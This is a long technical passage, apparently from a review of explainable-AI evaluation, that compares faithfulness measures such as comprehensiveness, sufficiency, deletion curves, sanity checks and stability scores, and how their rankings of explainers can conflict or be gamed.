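Suppose a model rates film reviews, and one review contains the words "great", "superb" and "truly". The model's score for "positive" starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.4 if the review contains "great" or "superb", and by another 0.4 if the review contains "truly" as well. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three words, and brackets that equal 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise,

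$$s = 0.1 + 0.4\,[a \text{ or } b] + 0.4\,[(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } c]$$

The complete review scores 0.9.

| Words in the explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "truly" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "great" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "great", "superb" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "great", "truly" | 0.4 | 0 |

If the explanation can contain only one word, "truly" is the best choice by comprehensiveness. Removing it lowers the score to 0.5, while removing "great" has no effect because "superb" is still there. The best choice by sufficiency is "great", which scores 0.5 on its own, compared with 0.1 for "truly". The best two-word explanation also differs between the two measures. Both results are correct, because the model gives its full score only when "truly" is present, but it gives "great" alone a higher score than "truly" alone.

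The insertion and deletion curves have the same problem. Ranking the words as "great", "truly", "superb" gives the best area under the insertion curve of any order (0.77) but the worst area under the deletion curve (0.50).

Infidelity depends on how many words the tester removes at a time. One simple attribution scores each word by how much the model's output drops when that word alone is removed, which is 0 for "great", 0 for "superb" and 0.4 for "truly". SHAP gives each word 0.27. When the tester removes single words, the simple attribution has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.05. When the tester removes pairs, SHAP does better, with 0.04 against 0.21 for the simple attribution. The simple attribution's faithfulness correlation also falls from 1 for single words to −1 for pairs, because its scores for "great" and "superb" add up to 0, while removing both words lowers the output by 0.8.

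Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a different attribution highest for the same output. Their example has only four features and a score that never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement doesn't require an unusual model. They argue that the choice between such measures has to be based on the explanation's purpose.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

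A tester can delete a word from a review, but an image classifier requires a value for every pixel and a credit model requires an income. Removing a feature therefore usually means replacing it, and the replacement value can determine the test's result.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 16 for the input (10, 2). Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 6, so a deletion test with zeros favours an explainer that ranks $x_1$ first. If the average values in the data are 9 and 0, replacing $x_1$ with its average lowers the output by only 1, while replacing $x_2$ with its average still lowers it by 6. A deletion test with averages therefore favours an explainer that ranks $x_2$ first, even though the model and the input are the same.

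*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) analysed this problem for linear models in general. When the model is linear, several explainers score each feature as its weight times its input value, which gives 10 and 6 in the example. These explainers include occlusion, which covers one feature at a time, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature as the input changes gradually from a reference to its actual value. They get the best possible deletion score when the replacement value is zero.

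The second result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. Picard and colleagues state that the best explainer for this test is saliency, which ranks features by their weights alone (1 and 3 in the example). The proof appears to contain a sign error, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so disturbing the largest weight first makes the deletion score worse. In the example, disturbing $x_2$ first gives average outputs of 17.5 and then 18, while disturbing $x_1$ first gives 16.5 and then 18. The result holds if the test subtracts the noise. The main conclusion holds either way, because the best order depends on the weights and input values in the replacement test but only on the weights in the noise test.

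They also used 11 replacement schemes to compare more than 15 explainers on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Some added noise or used a single colour, others shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, and others kept only part of the image's frequencies. The explainers' ranking on the deletion test changed so much between schemes that a researcher could pick a scheme to favour a particular explainer.

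The insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because the test relies heavily on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike the data the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured this by the distance from each partly replaced image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. An insertion test begins with a fully replaced image, so the explainer that returns the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps scores best. That may have little to do with which pixels mattered in the original photograph. On a second type of network, a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was slightly unstable as well.

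An image that looks empty to a person may still carry information for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave the classifier images made entirely of replacement pixels, it confidently predicted a class for most of the replacement schemes. They also found a trade-off among the existing schemes, since those that removed more information pushed the images further out of distribution.

This makes it hard to choose a replacement by looking at the model's output alone. Sokol and Flach treated a large change in output as a sign that a fill had removed more of the image. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, drew the opposite conclusion for models that process scanned documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the words and image patches at random and chose the replacement that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information,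 so a larger loss of accuracy probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a small loss can also mean the information is still there, as it was when LIME's average colours left the dog recognisable. A tester needs to measure the effects of lost information and unfamiliar inputs separately, as Picard and colleagues do.

For text, *Robust Infidelity* (2023) considers measures that mask words until the predicted class changes. It points out that removing words from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, however well the explainer has ranked them. On 86% of the samples, one classifier's prediction never changed during masking, so those explanations all got the worst possible score regardless of their quality. Earlier work had found that two models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can also get very different scores, depending on the random numbers they started training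 with. If one model's explanations score higher than another's, the difference may therefore reflect how the models respond to masked text.

### How far the rankings differ in practice

The most extensive comparison of the measures is *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 measures to 17 explainers, with images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds as inputs. Eleven of the measures are meant to test faithfulness.

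On images, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, came first on sufficiency and 11th or lower on the other ten measures. LRP attention, an explainer for transformer networks, came last on sufficiency and first on three of the other measures. A researcher who reported only one measure could have presented either explainer as the best or as one of the worst.

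Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks that different measures gave an explainer were closer together than random ranks would be. For three explainers related to SHAP, the ranks were significantly closer in a large majority of cases, but for four others, including occlusion, they were significantly closer in only about 27% of cases. They recommend using many measures and reporting both the average rank and the spread. That is better than choosing one measure, but the average still depends on which measures are included. Several of the eleven measures are variants of deletion, so an average counts the same idea several times.

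Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, which compared 15 explainers on three collections of photographs and two classifiers. One explainer, Absolute Gradient, scores each pixel by how strongly the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Another, Flow-IG, is a version of integrated gradients that uses an image generator to produce the intermediate images. Flow-IG had a much better average deletion area than Absolute Gradient (0.14 against 0.28) but a slightly worse insertion area (0.335 against 0.346). Their own method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 random noise images, came first on both measures, so the two measures don't always disagree.

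Saifullah and colleagues provide the best evidence that the measures can agree. They tested 13 explainers with four models and eight sets of documents. AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two other measures ranked the explainers in much the same way. Infidelity and a measure called monotonicity did not correlate with any of the rest. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because even slight noise in the curve counts as a failure. Nearly every explainer got almost the same infidelity score.

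Some of this agreement probably comes from the study's design. All the measures that replaced features used the same replacement values as the explainers, while the infidelity measure added noise to the inputs. Occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records the change, was the most faithful explainer overall. The tests measured how well it predicted the effect of an operation it had already performed on smaller parts of the same page, though it may still be an excellent explainer for documents.

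Kavak and Wachinger's result may reflect a similar advantage. Their tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, usually a mid-tone in photographs. The noise images in their method also average out to a mid-tone, whereas ordinary integrated gradients starts from black. In a linear model, integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion score when its reference matches the test's replacement, so the similar tones would have favoured the new method. Repeating the test with black replacements would show how much of the method's lead depends on that similarity.

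How closely two measures agree also depends on whether results are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a new measure and compares it with older ones. When results from all datasets and models were pooled, the new measure's rank correlation was 0.63 with faithfulness correlation but only 0.12 with infidelity. Within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, where someone would choose between explainers, the correlations averaged 0.45 and 0.43. Infidelity is a squared error, so its size depends on the scale of the model's output. Pooling can therefore hide agreement about which explainer is better for a given model. The averages cover 1,040 combinations, but there were only four explainers to rank in each.

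### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A measure can also lose its value when people optimize for it, as *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes. Researchers check that a proxy correlates with the quality they care about in a group of existing systems. Others then build new systems to raise the proxy, and nobody knows whether the correlation holds for the new systems.

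Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how bad the result can be. They took a model that classified film reviews and added a detector to tell whether a text was a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review with the highlighted words missing. Complete reviews went to the original model. For the other texts, the combined system gave the class predicted for the complete review a score of 0 if the highlighted words were missing and 1 if only those words were present.

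The system's accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same, and so did the explanations people would normally see. But the comprehensiveness score for explanations based on attention, the weights a language model places on different words, rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the best score any real explainer had achieved with the unaltered model (0.38, for LIME).

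The altered system does depend on the highlighted words in the sense that comprehensiveness measures, but only for texts that a tester has cut up. Someone who wants to know why the system classified a complete review as positive learns nothing new from the higher score. Nobody is likely to add a detector for cut-up texts by accident, but a company that had to publish a comprehensiveness score would have a reason to add one.

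It is more common, and more defensible, to optimise the explainer and leave the model alone. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a neural network to rank pixels so that the ranking does well on insertion and deletion curves. The training repeats these steps:

1. The network ranks the pixels of a training image.
2. The training program picks a random number $k$ and keeps the top $k$ pixels.
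3. It replaces the others with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the ranking network so that the classifier's score for its original class rises.

After training on 10,000 images, the network can rank the pixels of a new image in about 0.004 seconds. RISE, which has to run the classifier on many masked copies, takes almost 13 seconds.

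Møller and colleagues tested the new explainer on 1,000 other images and four classifiers, scoring it by the insertion area minus the deletion area. The explainer averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. They suggest that it sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without testing changes to the new image.

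These results show that the training worked and carries over to new images. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the explainer was trained and tested with nearly the same procedure. The researchers therefore looked at other measures. To change ResNet50's prediction, they had to replace 16.8% of the image when they followed the new ranking and 24.2% when they followed RISE. But they replaced the pixels with zeros, which the training had also used. The new explainer still beat RISE and integrated gradients when they calculated the curves separately with noise, zeros and blur, but those are the three replacements used in training. A replacement not used in training, such as shuffled pixels, would be a stronger test.

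The method also treats deletion as the reverse of insertion, because the paper's formula removes the most important pixels last. The usual deletion curve removes them first, and the film review shows that insertion and deletion can then give higher scores to opposite rankings.

If insertion and deletion curves define a faithful ranking, there is no reason to object to any of this, because a better score means a better explanation. The paper's title seems to reflect that condition. But the findings of Picard and colleagues make that definition hard to accept, at least for insertion, because most of the score comes from images that the classifier would never normally see.

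*Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains an explainer directly on deletion and insertion, and presents this as an advantage over methods that rely on assumptions about the data or the model. Kavak and Wachinger criticise the explainer DiffIG for learning from the same measure that its developers then used to evaluate it. They point out that in the developers' own experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the learned guidance switched off. Most of the improvement seems to have come from averaging over several paths, so optimising for the test may have added little to the score while making it harder to trust.

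### Repairs and their limits

Remove and retrain (ROAR) was an early fix for the problem that altered inputs differ from the model's training data. The tester takes the features that an explainer ranked highest, removes them from both the training and test data, retrains the model, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Since the new model was trained on altered inputs, a loss of accuracy can't simply be due to the test inputs being unlike its training data.

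Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the model people wanted to explain. Suppose a bank's model relies heavily on income, and job title predicts income almost perfectly. Without income, the retrained model can learn to use job title instead and lose very little accuracy. ROAR would then give a low score to an explainer that had correctly identified income as important to the original model. ROAR also scores an explainer over a whole dataset, so an applicant can't use it to check whether one explanation is right.

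Another fix is to train the model on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half by a random amount, from no words to every word. Without this training, models did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always picks the most common class, a clear sign that masked text confused them. With it, they did about as well as expected for text with no words.

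This method has an advantage over ROAR because the tester examines the model that is actually in use. But it took roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method. It also doesn't settle whether to prefer comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because the film-review model would give the same conflicting results even if it had seen masked reviews in training.

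EVAL-X evaluates explainers that select a few words and pass only those to a classifier. It leaves the original model alone and trains a separate one on randomly masked text, which then tries to predict the right answer from the selected words. It is meant to catch explainers that encode the answer in their selection, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the answer that still got the best possible score.

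Filling the gaps in an image with realistic content from an image generator can restore the information the tester meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap based on the rest of the picture, which can mean adding more snow.

Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image made for each classifier. An optimisation procedure starts with the typical mix of coarse and fine detail in the training photographs and rearranges it until the output of the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible. The result looks different for every network, and some of the images would not look blank to a person. The method removed information better than existing schemes while staying closer to the training data. However, the procedure may not find the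 best image, and it requires access to the inside of the network. Picard and colleagues show that their method improves this trade-off, but they do not show that the new ranking of explainers is correct.

Combining insertion and deletion takes less computation. The symmetric relevance gain subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, and earlier tests with six explainers suggested that the subtraction made rankings more stable. When Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 explainers and ten replacement schemes, the ranking still depended on the replacement. They think the earlier tests looked stable because they left out the schemes that remove the most information. Subtraction can also cancel out real differences. In the film review, every order of the three words gets the same result, 0.27, although their insertion and deletion areas differ.

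A low score doesn't always mean that the explainer could have done better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns the explanations into a simple predictor, tests it on new data, and estimates the best result possible for any explanation that adds up separate scores. For the film-review model, the best possible weighted sum accounts for only about 69% of the variation in the model's score across the eight combinations of words, so a tester who knew that limit would not count the other 31% against SHAP.

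## Testing against known answers, random models and repeated runs

Removal tests are hard to interpret when the altered inputs are unlike the model's training data. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing the explainer on cases where they already know the correct explanation. They can also randomize the model to check that the explanation changes, or rerun the explainer on the same input to check that it gives the same result.

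### Building a case with a known answer

The most common way to get a known answer is to design the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes images with circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. A classifier learns to name the shape, and a heatmap scores well if it highlights the shape and nothing else. This assumes the classifier uses the whole shape, but it could recognise a square from its corners alone.

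In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can ignore features designed to be relevant. They designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images by using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed the network used both would have penalised an explainer for correctly giving the central objects no importance.

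They solved this by setting the network's weights by hand. One of their networks has 17 layers and counts the pixels of certain colours to find which of those colours is most common. Every pixel in the coloured patches affects the result, because it counts either for or against the winning colour, so the right attribution is known, including its sign. The explainer DeepSHAP found the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour.

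A failure like this disproves the claim that an explainer is faithful for every network of that kind. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because networks that learn from data may work very differently from one that counts pixels.

Transparent models supply the answer through their rules or weights, as in the original tests of LIME, but they too tend to be simpler than the models people need explained. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which explainers had trouble even with known rules. As the number of features grew, rule-based explainers no longer found all the features in the rules. Attribution methods also missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

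To test an explainer, it is sometimes enough to know which of two models should rely more on a feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects onto scenes and gave each image one label for the object and another for the scene. The object should matter more to a model that names objects than to one that names scenes. Some explainers were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. The comparison can reveal such errors even when the correct score for each pixel is unknown, but it can't show whether the scores are the right size.

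### Measuring the answer on a trained network

Another option is to train a network normally and then measure what it uses. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, was designed for this. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its class. The tester replaces one part with the background behind it and records how much the network's output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered picture resembles pictures the network was trained on.

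Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. The results for silhouettes depended on the measure used to compare the explanations with the known answer. One measure adds up the overlap between the explanation's scores and the known answer's, and a perfect match scores 1. On this measure, the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, scored 0.38 and LIME 0.29. Another measure tests how well the explanation's scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and chance performance scores 0.5. On this measure, LIME scored 0.93 and the gradient 0.50.

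On the tabular data, the gradient scored 0.98 on overlap, while the next-best explainer scored 0.78 and LIME 0.56. But the test almost guaranteed this result, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature's value drops by one hundredth of its range, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. In the earlier model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$, small equal drops make the second feature three times as important as the first, whereas the deletion test with zeros had favoured the first.

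These answers therefore still come from removal tests, though much cleaner ones than usual. If a bird's wings and tail are each enough on their own to identify it, both still get an importance of zero, like "great" and "superb" in the film review.

### What human annotations measure

Real photographs have no known correct explanation, so researchers often ask people to mark the part that matters. As with the outlines on chest X-rays, agreement with these marks measures plausibility, because the annotators know about the subject but not about the network.

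People's judgements of explanations can closely follow their expectations, as a survey reported by Stefanowski shows. Zofia Frackowiak asked 148 people which features matter most for recognising various animals, and which of several explanations of a network's output they thought best. In some cases the two sets of answers were strongly correlated. For example, people who expected an elephant's trunk to matter tended to prefer one explainer, and people who expected stripes to matter on tigers and zebras tended to prefer another. People could answer both questions without knowing which features the network had used.

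Annotations can still show a tester where to look. If a heatmap highlights something that no expert marked, a further test, such as swapping the X-ray markers, can help the tester find out why. The heatmap may even show a real pattern that no expert has noticed.

### A feature that helps but carries no information

Even with a designed dataset and a fully transparent model, researchers can disagree about the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a small example that works like noise-cancelling headphones. A signal $z$ is either 1 or −1, and the model has to predict it, so $y = z$. One microphone records the signal plus a hum $d$, and another records only the hum:

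$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The hum is independent of the signal, so $x_2$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance. If the hum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, guessing from the sign of $x_1$ alone is wrong about 31% of the time. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a model that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right. This model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 although $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

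Suppose the signal is 1 and the hum is 3, so the readings are 4 and 3 and the model outputs 1. The explainers then give these scores:

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's weights) | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, averaging over all values of a missing reading | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, averaging over values that fit the known reading | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Pattern (covariance of each reading with the output) | 1 | 0 |

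LIME's weights are roughly proportional to the gradient here, so LIME also gives importance to the hum. The nearest counterfactual on the boundary between the two classes has both readings at 3.5, so it changes $x_2$ as much as $x_1$. A suppressor can even get the largest weight. If the second microphone recorded the hum at half strength, for example, its weight would have to be −2.

Perturbation metrics don't detect a problem, because replacing $x_2$ with zero raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 4, so an explainer that highlights it would pass a removal test. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target. It reports that many popular explainers also did poorly by this standard on a larger dataset of this kind.

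### The demand for a formal problem

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that this failure undermines most of what people want from explanations. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically related to the target. The first three methods in the table lack this property.

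In one medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might conclude that older people are at greater risk, or that the model is wrong. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove that attribute's effect on another feature. An auditor could mistake this correction for discrimination.

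Haufe and colleagues blame the way researchers develop explainers. Researchers usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses, so the algorithm defines what "importance" means. LIME's inventors, for instance, never specified which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what users need to know, then state this as a formal problem with conditions for a correct answer. Researchers would next design a method to solve that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would improve secondary qualities such as robustness only after that.

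This goes further than Sokol and Vogt's principle that the context should determine the criteria, because it also requires a mathematical statement of what counts as a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues expect there to be several such statements, since a regulator checking for discrimination and a developer looking for unused features ask different questions. They admit that no formal proof can show that a statement captures what the users meant.

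### Right about the model, wrong about the world

An obvious reply is that the weight of −1 is correct, because the model subtracts $x_2$, and changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. If an explanation is supposed to describe the model, it should include $x_2$.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) provide a basis for this reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They compared the two versions of SHAP in the table and argued that the choice depends on the application. Averaging over all values of a missing feature gives credit only to features the model uses. Averaging over values that fit the known features can also give credit to unused features that are correlated with the used ones. For a model of five-year mortality that didn't use body mass index, this second version still gave body mass index some importance.

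Chen and colleagues recommend that explanations of a bank's refusal be true to the model. They let imaginary applicants change up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the first version of SHAP. This result illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because in a linear model that version ranks features by exactly how much changing them to their averages would lower the model's output.

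Their other example is the search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version found more of the 40. A biologist wants to find the genes that affect the response and has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular model uses.

The reply successfully defends faithfulness, but much of what Haufe and colleagues say about use still holds. A loan applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what would change the model's output, but a doctor who wants to prevent a death needs to know what would change the patient's condition. A faithful explanation may lead the doctor to change something that has no effect on that condition.

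The version of SHAP meant to be true to the data doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives the hum a score of 0.12. Pattern gives the hum zero, but if a third microphone recorded the signal perfectly and the model ignored it, Pattern would wrongly score that microphone as highly as the first.

### A causal model as the answer key

"What if the hum were different?" can mean changing only the second reading or turning off the source of the hum. Setting only the second reading to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. Turning off the source changes both readings, to 1 and 0, and leaves the output at 1. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the outputs differ because of how the readings arise.

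Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that the missing answer key for explanations is the causal model of whatever the question is about. A structural causal model has an equation for how each variable depends on its causes, along with the probabilities of any outside influences. The equations for the microphones and the subtraction form a very small model of this kind, which is enough to answer both versions of the question.

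Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model's workings and individual decisions, and states two theorems. Under standard assumptions, such as no hidden common causes, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. It is also necessary, because any different causal model would give a wrong answer to at least one.

The two theorems are less informative than they sound because they follow almost directly from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models. Karimi denies that this makes the theorems empty, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers can define and approximate even though they rarely have it.

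Approximating it is hard because unmeasured variables can make one thing look like the cause of another, and several causal models often fit the same data equally well. Karimi accepts that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another, but thinks partial causal knowledge is better than none, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

The proposal helps most with questions about the world, such as whether treating high blood pressure would save a patient. It helps less with questions about a neural network's own workings, because the network's weights and connections already form a complete causal model of them. Karimi notes that nobody can follow billions of these parts, and wants methods that group them into a few meaningful variables. A tester can check a short explanation against the full causal model, but still has to judge whether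 it summarises that model well.

### Scrambling the model

A tester without any answer key can still check that the explanation depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, which works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and make the heatmap again.
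3. Continue towards the first layer until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If the heatmaps look the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing anything about the relationship between images and labels.

The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. People may have found them convincing because they traced the object's outline. In a related finding,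 *Feature salience* (2026) reports that how much a feature stands out affects explanations more than how informative it is for the task.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the plus and minus signs of the pixels' scores. Adebayo and colleagues compared the order of the scores before and after randomisation. The heatmaps stayed similar when they ignored the signs, and people could still make out the bird in the picture, but the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were random if the signs were kept.

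Integrated gradients can seem unaffected by randomising the network if the signs of its scores are ignored, because it roughly multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to it. The image hasn't changed, so bright pixels get large positive or negative scores both before and after. Suppose four pixels have values of 1, 2, 10 and 20, and their scores are 1, −2, 10 and −20. If randomising the network reverses every sign, the rank correlation between the old and new scores is −1 with signs and 1 without them.

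Later papers also found that the result depends on how the test is run. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of network, and the heatmaps seemed more alike when compared by their scores than by the order of those scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the network, although Adebayo and colleagues had got identical results from two ways of drawing the random weights.

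*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the result depends on the images and the task. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The revised test uses images that contain, for example, both a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another the digit, and a good heatmap should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version.

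Guided backpropagation may therefore be able to show which object a network uses, despite its poor result in 2018. The revised test is closer to a known-answer test such as Yang's, and provides better evidence because it checks where the heatmap highlights as well as whether it changes. But highlighting the digit instead of the shape is an easy task, and a heatmap could do that while still ranking the pixels within the digit badly.

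Passing the original test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. An explainer could seed a random-number generator with the model's weights and display the resulting noise. The explainer would pass because the noise would change completely whenever the weights changed.

### Repeating the explanation

Stability tests check whether an explanation stays the same when it should. Methods such as LIME depend on random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes a measure that averages the correlations between ten explanations of one prediction.

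A low score is a useful warning, because the applicant's explanation should not depend on when the bank ran the software. Taking more samples may solve the problem. A high score shows only that chance has little influence on the explanation. An explainer without random steps always gets a perfect score, and so does one that makes the same mistake every time, like the version of LIME whose grey fill looked like segment B.

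Other measures compare explanations of similar inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a worst-case version and one that averages over the inputs near $x$. With $\phi(x)$ for the explanation of $x$, the worst case is

$$\max_{z \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(z) \rVert}{\lVert x - z \rVert}$$

and a lower value means a more stable explanation. The benchmark by Klein and colleagues includes six measures of this general type, and three of them judge the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation.

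These measures give an explainer a poor score if similar applicants get different explanations, even when the model treats those applicants differently. Suppose the bank's model takes card debt into account only for people who earn less than £30,000. Two applicants with the same debt who earn £29,990 and £30,010 then need different explanations, so a faithful explainer would score poorly. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this objection, and also points out that an explainer would be perfectly stable if it gave everyone the same explanation, however wrong.

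A constant explanation gets a perfect score because the measures depend only on differences between explanations. Newer measures have the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines perfect stability as no change under slight noise. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) describes a robustness score that was undefined when an explainer gave every feature a score of zero, as one version of SHAP did for some overfitted models. The remedy was to add the same tiny number to every feature's score before rescaling the scores to add up to 1, so five zeros each become 0.2. If the explainer also returns only zeros for the slightly altered inputs, its empty explanation is rated perfectly robust.

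*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) proposes two tests for these measures. Exact explanations read from a transparent model should get the best possible score, and random explanations the worst. The first test is reasonable only if the model changes smoothly, since exact explanations of the bank's £30,000 rule would rightly be unstable. Neither test would detect a measure that gives constant explanations high scores.

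An explainer that always gives the same output would fail a test that randomises the model, because its output would not change. One that shows new noise for every input would usually fail a stability test. But an explainer could pass both tests by using the model's weights to generate one meaningless pattern and showing it for every input. Only a case with a known answer would reveal that the pattern had nothing to do with the prediction.

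## Choosing the test that fits the use: reasons for refusing credit

The tests described so far can rule out some bad explainers, but two reasonable tests of faithfulness may still give their best scores to different explanations of the same refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender should choose between such tests based on the claim being made about the model and what people will use the explanation for. They apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

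### Three choices in every test

Their framework covers tests that leave the model alone and compare its output for the original input with its output for altered inputs. Anyone who designs such a test makes three choices:

1. Which comparisons to make. The tester might replace the features that the explanation names, replace all the others, or replace random sets.
2. What counts as a favourable response of the model. The score might have to fall, stay high, or change by the amount that the explanation predicts.
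3. How to combine the results, for instance as an average or a correlation.

Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices together a faithfulness specification, $\Sigma = \langle \nu, \ell, \mathcal{A} \rangle$. The faithfulness of an explanation $e$ of the model's score $s$ for the input $x$ is then

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

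Here $\nu$ is the distribution from which the tester draws each comparison $\omega$, the rule $\ell$ grades the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades. Four of the earlier tests look like this:

| Test | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
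| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed in growing sets | Score falls | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size replaced | Drop follows the sum of the features' scores | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks any two explanations the same way the original does. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test for the same response and differ only in their comparisons.

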